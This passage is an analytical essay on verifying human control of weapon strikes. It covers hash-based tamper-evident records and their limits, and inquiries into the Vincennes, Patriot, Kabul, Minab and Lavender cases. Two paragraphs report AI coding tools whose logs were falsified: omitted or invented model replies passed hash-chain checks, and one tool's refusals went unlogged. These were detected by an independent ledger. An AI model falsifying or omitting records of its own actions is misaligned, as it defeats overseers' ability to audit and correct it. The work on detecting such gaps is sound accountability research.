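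For the lorry, the value of protecting civilians might lead to the norm that the operator checks the load, and then to the requirement that she opens a live view of it before approving the attack. Software could flag any approval she gave without opening that view. Slower checks, such as comparing what she said with the images, could take place at random intervals.

Verdiesen treats the weapon as a black box, because manufacturers often keep its software secret and reviewers may lack the training to understand it. The requirements cover only what goes into the weapon, what it does, and what people do before and after. The method therefore suits states that, like Türkiye, refuse to share source code. Its weak step is turning a norm into a requirement, because someone has to decide, for example, that opening the view counts as checking the load.

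Verdiesen also mapped existing military controls, such as mandates, rules of engagement and after-action reports, and found two gaps during deployment. Nobody controls the specific actions that a fully autonomous weapon takes to reach its goal, and no independent institution oversees the weapon's use as it happens. The second gap is hard to fill from outside. Altmann considers real-time monitoring too intrusive because it could impede operations and help an enemy. A national inspector at headquarters could watch more safely, but other states would have little reason to trust the inspector's reports. Gubrud and Altmann would let the state keep its records secret during the fighting but make any later changes to them detectable.

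### The black boxes and the glass boxes

Their scheme uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The code changes if any part of the file changes, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. One widely used type is 256 bits long whether the file is a short message or an hour of video. The chance that an altered file happens to have the same hash is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or roughly 1 in 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to construct such a file. The scheme works as follows:

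1. The control station saves the full record in a "black box", which stays in the state's custody. The weapon saves its own data in the same way.
2. The station computes the record's hash and stores it in a "glass box" with the time of the engagement command. The glass box is a tamper-resistant device whose hardware and software are public. Gubrud and Altmann call the hash and time together a "use of force identifier".
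3. Immediately after the engagement, the station sends the identifier to the weapon, where a second glass box stores it. This box also detects the launch or shot and records its time and a hash of the weapon's data.
4. An international treaty body collects the contents of the glass boxes during inspections and checks that the boxes still work. Altmann adds that a national server could transmit the identifiers over a secure channel.
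5. Months later, the body asks for the original record of an attack, computes its hash again and compares the two.

The body could pick attacks to check at random or in response to a suspicion. Altmann expects the check to come months after the attack, probably not much more than a year, so that the record no longer matters to the fighting.

Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief who stole the body's database would get only strings of gibberish. That is true of the hashes, but the thief would also get the times, which would reveal when each console fired and how often. If a log entry is short enough to have only a few thousand plausible versions, an enemy can also hash them all and see which one matches, so the software should add a long random number to the entry before hashing it.

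### The lorry's record, eight months later

The lorry munition destroys itself on impact, along with any glass box on board. Altmann proposes that such munitions send their data to the control station before the strike, and that the station compute both hashes. In this invented example, the hashes are shortened to six characters, and a third covers the seconds when the operator could still have cancelled.

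| Second | Event | In the state's black box | In the station's glass box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The operator approves | Screen, hands, voice, identities, approval | a41f09, second 12 |
| 13 | The munition reports that it has the approval and is diving | The munition's report and images | 7be2c3, second 13 |
| 44 | The signal ends on impact | The rest of the recording | d05518, second 44 |

Eight months later, two families say their sons were sitting on the load. The treaty body requests the record. Suppose an officer has cut two seconds showing the men from the rear-camera video, before second 12. The file now produces the hash 3c96e8 instead of a41f09. The officer cannot make the edited file produce the old hash by adjusting it further, or change the copy of the hash that the body already holds. The body therefore knows that the file differs from the one the station hashed, but not who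 changed it or where. A damaged disk would also change the hash, so the state should have a chance to explain.

The officer could also lose the file, and no one can restore it from the hash. States will deliberately lose the most damaging files if there are no consequences, but treating every missing file as a violation would penalize a state whose archive was bombed. Zhao would report a lost log as a record-keeping failure, separate from the verdict on the claim. Depositing encrypted copies with the treaty body would prevent such losses, but Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, prefers to give it only hash-based signatures, so that it holds no full record that anyone could ever decrypt.

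A state may be willing to release the video but not its radio settings. If the record has only a single hash, the body can't check the video alone, because it needs the whole file to compute the hash. A Merkle tree lets the body check each part separately. For example, the software could divide the record into eight parts, hash each part, and then hash the results in pairs until one hash remains. To check any one part, the body would need only that part and three other hashes to recompute the final one. *Mandato* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, seals batches of records in this way. The treaty would have to specify which parts a state may withhold. Otherwise, a state might release only the parts that help its case.

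### What a match proves

A matching hash proves that the file has not changed since the station hashed it. If the weapon's glass box survives and contains the console's identifier, it also shows that this console was linked to this weapon around the time of the engagement.

Gubrud and Altmann require the console's time to be earlier than the weapon's, because otherwise the command could not have caused the shot. But this order doesn't prove that the command did cause it. If the munition began its dive at second 9 and the operator approved at second 12, her approval still came before the impact at second 44. The weapon's log therefore has to include the time when the weapon began the attack. A glass box can detect a missile launch fairly easily, but the start of a dive is harder to detect without relying on the munition's own software.

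A matching hash does not prove that the inputs were true. If the camera picture was a minute old, the hash protects a record of an old picture. It also does not prove that the operator understood what she saw. A detailed read-back in the record is evidence that she did, though the hash shows only that nobody added the read-back later. Zhao counts understanding among the things that cannot be established even when every record is present, which is slightly too pessimistic for a weapon crew.

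The record can also be false from the start. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making an AI coding tool write a false log as it ran. The log used a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the previous entry. In 14 runs the tool left out a reply from the AI model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

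Even so, hashing makes lying much harder, because a state has to lie before it knows which strikes will cause trouble. An officer who learns about the two men a week later is too late to remove them from the record. To be safe, a state would have to falsify records within seconds for every strike that might turn out badly.

### Attacks that nobody recorded

An attack missing from the record is harder to detect than a change to an existing entry. Zhao shows why with a proof that rests on simple assumptions. Suppose a unit made 27 strikes in March, all approved by an operator, and has 27 valid records. In another possible history, a weapon also carried out a 28th strike without approval, and nobody recorded it. The unit's records are identical in both histories. An inspector who reads only the records must reach the same verdict in both, so an inspector who never wrongly clears a unit cannot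 clear this one in either history. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because the 27 records are valid in both.

The unit's claim that every strike was approved is easier to disprove than to confirm. An inspector can disprove it by finding one strike that certainly happened but has no approval in a complete log of approvals. To confirm it, the inspector needs an independent record that would have revealed any unapproved strike. Zhao also assumes that the unit may omit actions but never invents them, although a state might stage approvals.

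Dai and colleagues tested such an independent record. They kept a ledger outside the coding tool, at the points where the tool exchanged messages with the AI model and with its surroundings, and compared the ledger with the tool's log in both directions. In a test whose rules they had fixed beforehand, this comparison flagged 64 of 66 altered logs and none of the 84 unaltered ones. Panels of three people who carefully read a different set of logs did worse, flagging 37 per cent of the altered ones and 10 per cent of the unaltered ones. Using the ledger, the researchers also found an omission that nobody had planted: in 19 of 28 runs, a widely used coding tool had refused replies from the model and logged neither the reply nor the refusal.

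These results apply only partly to weapons, because the coding tools could not act without passing messages through the ledger, while a weapon that attacks by itself may send no message. The independent record therefore has to be on the weapon, where Gubrud and Altmann put their second glass box. They would also require states to register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty body, but a state could leave some unregistered.

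Inspectors could count stocks of munitions that destroy themselves. If a unit received 40 munitions, has 12 left and holds 27 identifiers, one munition is unaccounted for. It may have crashed or struck something without approval. If munitions go missing much more often than they crashed in trials, inspectors have a reason to ask for more information. But a state is unlikely to share these counts during a war, because they reveal how fast it is running out of munitions.

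Whole stretches of a log can disappear too. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, points out that a hash chain does not stop an attacker from deleting the complete log or replacing it with a new chain. The design therefore periodically signs the latest hash or stores it with a separate trusted service. The longer the interval, the more recent history could vanish unnoticed. If inspectors visit every 90 days and a unit makes four strikes a day, up to 360 identifiers depend on the physical security of the glass box. Sending them out every hour would usually leave one or none at risk.

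### Staged operators

Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave the command. People can lend each other their keys. A state could let software choose the targets and pay someone to press the button, or feed a recording of someone's hands into the console's camera channel.

To prevent someone from passing off an earlier recording as live, a console could show a new random number that the operator has to type in view of the camera. Gubrud and Altmann suggest an unmistakable physical action to start each engagement, and an exchange of confirmations between operator and system. These measures show that someone was there and awake, but a person hired to approve everything can comply with all of them.

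Patterns across many strikes are more revealing. Altmann suggests that inspectors look for reactions that seem too fast for a human, and for swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control. For example, if five operators approved 40 strikes in one minute, they had an average of 7.5 seconds for each, whereas trained operators in the lorry trials needed 20 seconds. Comparing an operator's times and refusals across different scenes would also help, if the unit records refusals and exercises the same way it records strikes.

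Random checks make routine falsification risky. By the rule of three, if 5 per cent of a state's records are false, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one false record. Inspectors still have to recognise a false record when they see it, and a single staged approval may look exactly like a real one.

### False clocks

When events are seconds apart, their recorded order is only as reliable as the clocks that timed them. If the console's clock is five seconds slow, it records an approval given at second 12 as happening at second 7, so the approval appears to come before a dive that began at second 9.

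An outside service can sign a hash of the record together with the time on its own clock, which proves that the record existed by then. A signature from second 8 would prove that the approval came before the dive, but one from second 13 would not show which came first. A unit under jamming might not get a signature for hours. *Mandato* uses such signatures, but only at periodic checkpoints, which would be too far apart for a 40-second decision window.

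Hashes can also establish the order of the approval and the dive without clocks. The console could send the approval's hash along with the approval, and the munition could include it in the log entry it makes before diving. Since the munition cannot record a hash before it exists, the approval must have come before the entry. Gubrud and Altmann's identifier reaches the weapon only after the engagement, so it is evidence of a link but not of this order. The method still relies on the munition's software to make the entry before the dive. Software designed to falsify the log could start the dive first and complete the entry when the approval arrived.

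### Jammed links and destroyed munitions

If jamming prevents the identifier from reaching the weapon, inspectors will find an engagement without a matching identifier. They cannot tell whether the link failed just after a genuine approval or nobody approved the attack, so a state could blame jamming every time. A stricter design would prevent the weapon from striking until it had received an approval and stored a hash of it. Any engagement without a stored hash would then be a violation, and jamming after the weapon had stored the hash would not destroy the evidence. However, an enemy could stop attacks by jamming the approvals.

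When a munition destroys itself, the control station handles all the evidence, both its own and the munition's. The station belongs to the state under inspection, and its software could rewrite the munition's report before hashing it. A glass box on the munition could prevent this by signing each message with a secret key that the state does not have. The station could then discard messages but not forge them. Numbering the messages would show whether any had been discarded from the middle of the record, but not from the end, where the last moments before the explosion may be missing anyway. Altmann says that rules for self-destructing weapons still need to be worked out. Kallenborn (2025) notes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that the wreckage may contain a flight log, though encryption may make it unreadable.

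### Records of a decision made before launch

A drone that operates for six hours without supervision receives no command before each strike. Every such strike would violate Gubrud and Altmann's treaty. If states allow these missions, hashes can still protect the record of the earlier decision. The staff would hash the planning file, including the traffic counts, the legal advice and the commander's answers to questions, and deposit the hash with an outside body before the launch. Nobody could then add a warning or an alternative plan to the file without detection.

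The staff would also hash the limits on area, time and number of engagements. The drone would log the position and time of each strike, and an inspector could compare the log with those limits to see whether the drone did what the commander authorised. The hash of the planning file would prove that the file existed before the launch, but not that the commander had read it.

### The claim that such weapons are unverifiable

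*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". It said legally binding restrictions would probably need effective verification, so it recommended that the US defence and energy departments develop technologies that could reassure other countries that a weapon works as intended, without revealing sensitive operational details.

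Altmann considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a weapon cannot attack autonomously, because the same drone can attack under human or computer control and the only difference may be its software. Armed forces would be very unlikely to let foreigners inspect that software, and even after a successful inspection someone could quickly install another version. He proposes that inspectors instead check afterwards whether each attack was under human control, which he believes they could do with adequate certainty.

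The commission's statement is too broad if it covers individual attacks, because a secure record could show that a state altered its account of a strike or that a weapon fired before anyone approved it. But Altmann wants verification because a state that secretly keeps banned weapons could fatally attack one that complied, and his scheme does not fully address that danger. A state that fears such an attack wants to know what its rival's drones could do in the future, which records of past attacks cannot show.

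Later writers also disagree about how feasible verification is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that technical verification is not ready for military AI. Nuclear inspectors could distinguish two outwardly identical Soviet missiles by measuring neutrons, but no comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will do harm. Comparing hashes is just as objective, but it tests a file rather than a weapon. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes verification as challenging but possible, for instance through intrusive inspections or limits on visible features such as size and payload. IAPS's *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that detailed regulation of mobile AI devices such as weapons will face severe political challenges.

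Altmann also thinks the main obstacle is political. Armed forces routinely record their remotely controlled attacks, so they would mainly need to add hashing software and glass boxes, and he calls the cost negligible compared with that of the weapons. States still have a reason to hesitate, because access that reassures an adversary can also reveal weaknesses the adversary could exploit in a later war, as War on the Rocks explains. Hashes avoid this problem only until the treaty body requests an original record, when the state has to reveal what its operators could see and how quickly they reacted. AMC Insights (2026) concludes that the most durable verification regimes arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way of detecting it.

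In 2024 Altmann still listed simulations, hardware tests and a systematic study of cheating as work to be done. The detection rates that Dai and colleagues achieved with coding tools can't replace this work, because they were measured without jamming or enemy fire.

Altmann suggests that states could start before there is a treaty by giving their hashes to a trusted intermediary, who would confirm on request that a recording is authentic. A state accused of bombing a bus could then prove that its video was the original. States would probably ask for this only when the video helped them, so the intermediary should also publish how many hashes it holds and how many requests for the original recordings each state has refused.

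## What investigators could establish after real strikes

In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner by mistake. The record of the incident is one of the fullest that an armed force has published about a mistaken attack. The ship routinely recorded what its radar tracked and which buttons its crew pressed, so investigators could compare what the crew believed with what their screens had shown.

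### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighter aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the US Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988). Navy analysts used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the aircraft's path second by second, as well as what the main console operators did and what information was available to them.

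The tapes contradict the crew's account of the airliner's altitude. The airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. The crew member who coordinated information about aircraft reported over an internal voice circuit that it was losing 1,000 feet a mile and speeding up towards the ship. His own console showed it climbing. Three others supported him, but the inquiry could not tell whether they had reached the same conclusion independently.

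The captain's adviser on air threats passed the report on without checking the console in front of him. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and found reliable.

The testimony did not match the tapes, so Fogarty asked a psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought their explanation, "scenario fulfilment", was the most reasonable. Someone who is sure that a fighter is attacking may misperceive readings that don't fit an attack. The crew's certainty probably came from an earlier mistake. An operator had not moved his equipment's range setting to follow the airliner, so he picked up a military identification signal, possibly from another aircraft at the airport. One officer suggested that the plane might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

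These findings complicate the question of whether the crew trusted the machine too little. The ship's combat system tracked the airliner accurately, but the crew trusted one another's reports over the tracking data. Kahn and colleagues wrote that the system had identified the airliner correctly, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained that it was never meant to recognise types of aircraft.

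The evidence shows that Captain Will Rogers did not understand the situation, because he wrongly believed that a fighter was diving at his ship. It also shows that his decision was carried out. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, the missiles launched 17 seconds later, and they hit the aircraft he had decided to engage.

There is also some evidence of deliberation. Rogers already had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he waited because the ship had detected no electronic emissions that matched an attacking fighter. It is less clear whether he would have kept waiting if his adviser had told him that the aircraft was climbing. The two senior reviewers disagreed about this, although they had the same tapes and testimony. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, while Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the matter because an aircraft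 at that height and distance could still attack.

Rogers also had some opportunity to refuse, though not much. He learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired, and Crist put his time to decide at less than a minute. Meanwhile, he was also directing a gun battle with one of his guns out of action. The large screens he relied on could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended that they show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

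### Patriot crews with little outside information

There is much less public evidence about the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, released a short summary of a classified report on the loss of the British Tornado and the American F/A-18. The Patriot system had misclassified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the other as a ballistic missile.

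The board wrote that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. It also said the displays needed to change. A largely automatic protocol suits a heavy missile attack, when crews have very little time, but it was a poor fit for this war, in which Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile.

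Even a rare error matters at that ratio. Suppose that the system mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would produce about four false alarms beside the nine real ones, and the share of false alarms would be

4.1 / (4.1 + 9) ≈ 0.31.

The error rate is invented, but the calculation shows why trust in alarms that is reasonable under missile attack can be dangerous when many friendly aircraft are flying. A crew would have to doubt almost a third of its alarms, with only about ten seconds to veto each one.

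The crews also had few ways to check. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and a battery could be "very much alone". MIT Technology Review notes that American radar planes were tracking the friendly aircraft and could in theory have told the batteries to hold fire. The crews could not have got the radar planes' information from the Patriot display, however closely they studied it.

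The claim of understanding fails here too, because a crew that knew the aircraft was friendly would have stopped the engagement. The other claims are harder to settle. The board said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, and its summary does not show whether a crew member ordered each launch or failed to stop it, so deliberation and effect both remain open. The crews had a formal opportunity to veto an engagement but little basis for using it. The board called for more operator involvement and control, a narrower conclusion than SpaceNews's summary that the machine had too much autonomy.

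### Eight hours of watching in Kabul

The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 suggests that a lack of time is not the main problem. Days earlier, a bombing at the city's airport had killed 13 American troops and more than 170 Afghans. A US team in Qatar wrongly identified Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, as a threat and followed him as he drove around the city. The Intercept (2021) reported that the surveillance lasted eight hours. The strike killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, including seven children.

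Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Inspector General of the US Air Force, reviewed the strike team's communications and the data and intelligence it had used, according to *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (Roll Call, 2021). His team also interviewed 29 people under oath. *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (Axios, 2021) quotes him attributing the strike to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns".

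More surveillance does not necessarily correct confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for an existing belief. If a team already suspects a driver of planning a bombing, it can mistake each ordinary errand for another step in the plan.

The team also missed a child who was visible on video in the compound two minutes before the launch. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that Said concluded nobody had noticed the child in real time. The team failed to notice what was on the screen, whereas the Patriot crews lacked the decisive information altogether.

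Said's findings refute the claim of understanding, because the team was wrong about Ahmadi and did not know that a child was there. They support the claim of effect, because the missile struck the target that people had chosen. The team had hours to refuse the strike, but only two minutes to do so after the child appeared. The published findings do not establish how late someone could still have stopped the strike.

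Confirmation bias counts against deliberation because it makes a decision less sensitive to facts that ought to change it. But it doesn't prove that the team would have struck anyone it suspected. To test that, an investigator would need the files on other people the team watched. If the team had cleared several suspects after finding innocent explanations for their behaviour, then evidence at least sometimes changed its judgement.

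### What a reasonable commander should have known

Said found no violation of the law of war, and Crowe found no culpable conduct aboard the Vincennes, although both knew that the people who fired had been badly mistaken. They could reach these conclusions because the law does not require a commander to be right.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A captain with less than a minute to decide is therefore required to make fewer checks than a planning staff with a month. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

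A court also judges the decision by the information available when the commander made it. The usual precedent is the German general Lothar Rendulic, who ordered the devastation of northern Norway in 1944 because he believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. He was wrong, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge in 1948 because, given how the situation appeared to him, he could honestly have judged the order justified. Lawyers now generally ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded, so an honest belief is not enough if the commander ignored information that was reasonably available.

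A finding that a strike was lawful is therefore poor evidence that anyone understood the situation. Rogers's superiors judged that he made a reasonable decision based on false information, so he could satisfy their reading of the law while completely misunderstanding the situation.

Whether someone "should have known" also depends on whose knowledge counts. An officer may reasonably rely on a database that another office failed to update. Each person can then have an excuse, even though the armed force as a whole did not do everything feasible to check the target. This problem is central to the most serious recent case.

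### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The International Commission of Jurists (2026) reported at least 175 deaths.

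Middle East Eye, citing the New York Times, reported that officers at US Central Command created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The dispute about AI concerns software that helped staff prepare targets, and the reported facts do not suggest that an autonomous weapon was involved.

The Pentagon has not published its findings. In October, officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been almost complete for months but that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the November elections. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item from 72news.ru that draws on The Atlantic, reported that there was still no official explanation as of 22 November.

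Most of what the public knows about the inquiry therefore comes from anonymous officials. According to them, the school had once been part of a military compound but had been walled off by 2017. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019 but entered them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, as Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* recounts. Later reviews of the building did not correct the targeting database.

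According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, planners reportedly used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. This account is hard to reconcile with commercial images from 2018 that showed a football pitch and children's play markings. Old imagery may not be the whole explanation, so the full inquiry should identify the exact image each reviewer saw.

The software is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs. It helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Officials said some staff relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed a fault in its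 software.

If both accounts are correct, the staff took the absence of a warning as reassurance, although nobody had made the software responsible for giving warnings. This resembles the errors of omission in automation bias experiments. The reports describe no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided to attack the school. Wan, Tefera and colleagues go further in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, describing humans deferring to an algorithm that had processed stale data. To confirm that, investigators would need to show what Maven displayed about this site, who saw it and what they did next. They could reconstruct the display by running the February version of the software on the February data.

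Other failures may have mattered as much. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm teams, and no member of them reviewed the site. American forces also struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds or less. That average does not show how long anyone spent on the school, because many people worked in parallel and prepared targets beforehand.

The reported evidence strongly suggests that whoever approved the strike did not understand what the target was, since the target file still described a military site. The missiles appear to have hit the coordinates that officers gave them, which is evidence that the officers' decision determined what was hit. The public does not know who gave the final approval, how long that person had, or what questions they asked, so it remains unsettled whether they had the opportunity to make a deliberate decision and did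 so.

A UN fact-finding mission did not wait for the Pentagon before finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in another strike the same day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court needs for a conviction. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the finding and said that only Iran had committed war crimes.

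Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch argued that the failure was not a "blameless mistake", even if nobody intended to hit a school, because the military had not taken all feasible precautions. The timing strongly supports her argument. Rogers faced an aircraft approaching at five or six miles a minute, whereas Washington chose when to begin its campaign and how many targets to strike on the first day. If an officer had only minutes to review the site, that might excuse the officer, but it would not explain why the review was so short.

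### Twenty seconds for a name on a list

Israel's Lavender system, whose use is disputed, also proposes targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. His sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people and that the army knew that about 10 per cent of its selections were wrong. They also said officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male.

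The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was a militant. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The officers described what people did, while the military largely described what its rules required, so analysts could have broken rules that did exist.

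Records made at the time could help decide between the accounts:

| Evidence | If approval was mostly a formality | If analysts examined each target |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened before approval | The name, the score and little else | Intelligence from other sources, opened by the analyst or a colleague |
| Staff rosters | Few working hours for many approvals | Enough hours for the checks |
| Reasons for approval | The same phrases for different people | Facts about the particular person |
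| Refusals | Mostly women whom the software had marked as men | Wrong nominations of several kinds |

Rosters can help investigators distinguish brief checks from proper examinations because the two require such different amounts of work. Checking 37,000 people for twenty seconds each would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If a proper examination took half an hour, the same list would take 18,500 hours, or more than 2,300 shifts. Auditors would have to base their calculation on the number of people the officers actually considered, since a mark from Lavender did not always lead to a strike.

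Investigators could also ask independent analysts to review a random sample of 300 approved targets, using the intelligence available at the time. If 10 per cent of Lavender's nominations were wrong and the officers caught none of them, about 30 of the 300 approvals would be wrong. If the officers caught 80 per cent of the wrong ones and refused no correct ones, about seven would be wrong. That difference is large enough to detect even if the analysts disagree about a few cases.

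To learn whether officers weighed the expected harm to a target's family and neighbours, auditors would also have to review the civilian casualty estimates and the decisions that followed them. Because the Israeli military controls the records, auditors could not be sure that a released log was complete and unaltered unless an outsider had received hashes of the records at the time.

### Knowing how it ended

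Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once one knows it. An investigator who knows that children died in Kabul will search the video for a child, but the team in Qatar was looking for a bomber. Said acknowledged to reporters that he had "the luxury of time to review that data over weeks", while the team had hours, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*.

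The same point can become an excuse, because almost any mistake looks understandable if an investigator stresses the pressure at the time. A blind review would test how much the pressure explains. Investigators could disguise the footage and show it at the original speed to 20 analysts who don't know the outcome, giving them the same false suspicion and the same additional tasks as the original team. If 15 analysts see the child, investigators would need to explain why the original team didn't, but if none do, the video or the way of working is probably at fault.

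Hindsight also affects which strikes anyone investigates. Suppose officers approve 100 strikes without looking properly, and two of the strikes kill civilians whom the officers should have noticed. Investigators will examine those two and probably never open the files on the other 98, although the decisions were equally careless. An armed force that wants to know how often its commanders deliberate has to review a random sample of strikes, including those that appear to have gone well. It should hide each strike's outcome from the reviewers until they have judged the decision.

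### Armed forces that investigate themselves

An outsider has good reason to doubt an institution's judgements about its own blame. Fogarty was Central Command's director of policy and plans, and his commander had ordered the inquiry. Crowe placed the principal responsibility on Iran, partly for letting an airliner fly into a battle. The Secretary of Defense then had an administrative censure withdrawn, as his memorandum in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows.

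The factual findings deserve more trust, especially where they embarrassed the Navy. Navy analysts showed that the airliner was climbing, and Crist criticised the adviser who had failed to look at his console. Outsiders could not have obtained the tapes or made the crew testify. The inquiry still lacked some evidence, including the airliner's flight recorder, which it had requested through diplomatic channels.

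Central Command first reviewed its own strike in Kabul, and the Secretary of Defense then ordered a review by Said, who was outside the chain of command. The second review was more independent, but Said still worked for the Department of Defense. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out that he repeatedly warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from this one. The criticism is that an inquiry into a single strike can miss a fault in the method behind many of them. If teams regularly treat ordinary errands as signs of a plot, the fault is in how they judge a suspect, and it will recur even when they have more time.

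Secrecy makes these judgements hard to check. Said's full report remained classified, and the Pentagon gave the public a one-page fact sheet, according to Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report*. He said that classification protected sources and methods. The 1988 report is a possible compromise, because its editors blacked out names and intelligence but left in enough for readers to test its conclusions, including the timeline, the altitudes and much of the testimony. Fogarty submitted it 25 days after the shootdown, whereas the Pentagon had released nothing comparable about Minab after almost nine months.

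American lawmakers demanded the Minab findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could still delay by declining to call the report complete. A deadline counted from the date of the strike, with an interim report if necessary, would be harder to avoid.

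### The person nearest the button

Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame and so protects the machine's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She developed the idea in a 2019 paper from cases such as the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Her warning applies to an operator who has a formal veto but lacks the time or information to use it.

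Time's early report on the Vincennes, *Blaming men not machines*, described leaked findings that blamed the sailors instead of their new combat system. The sailors had misread or ignored accurate data, but the captain's large screens did not show altitude in real time. A different design might have exposed the mistake before he fired.

The official outcomes fit Elish's argument less well. Crowe cleared the crew, and Said attributed the Kabul strike to an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, none of whom he found criminally negligent. In both cases, little blame fell on anyone, including the operator. Blame can disappear or fall unfairly on the operator when an inquiry fails to connect each error to the person who could have prevented it.

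The phrase "relied too heavily on AI" could put the blame for Minab on a few analysts who had minutes for each target, although other people had set the pace of the campaign, cut the civilian-harm teams and left the 2019 warning in a separate system. An investigator can reduce this risk by establishing opportunity and effect before judging what the operator should have understood. For the Patriot crews, that would mean asking who sent them to war with a faulty identification system and weak links to other radars before asking why they believed their screens.

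## Checks by outsiders who have no access to the records

The inquiries into the Vincennes and Kabul strikes depended on tapes, messages and witnesses that only the attacking military could supply. If a state withholds them, outsiders have only what they can film, intercept or collect from the ground. Inspections and stored hashes also require the state's cooperation.

Kallenborn proposes that outsiders look for three signs of autonomy: weapons that react faster than a person could, more simultaneous attacks than the available operators could handle, and recovered drones that have no means of receiving commands. Intercepted orders, doctrine, training and published policy can supply further evidence. His essay draws on a longer journal article, *Sherlock Drone*, in which Kallenborn and Plichta present drone forensics, the technical examination of recovered drones, as an emerging method for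 national security, law enforcement and global security. All three signs help establish whether a person or a machine was in control during the attack, but they are much weaker evidence of what anyone understood or considered.

### Reactions too fast for a person

People need roughly a fifth of a second to react to something they see, and a remote pilot also has to wait for the picture to arrive and the command to travel back. If a drone turns towards a lorry a tenth of a second after the lorry leaves a tunnel, the pilot almost certainly didn't order the turn in response to seeing the lorry come out. To show this, outsiders need video or radar data precise enough to time the turn, and they have to rule out that the pilot was following the lorry with another camera and anticipated its exit.

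Even proof that a machine was steering doesn't show whether a person chose the target. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes the Molniya, a Russian attack drone. In its ordinary version, an operator locks onto a target, and machine vision then corrects the flight path, even if jamming cuts the link. Very fast corrections in the last seconds are therefore normal when a person chose the target.

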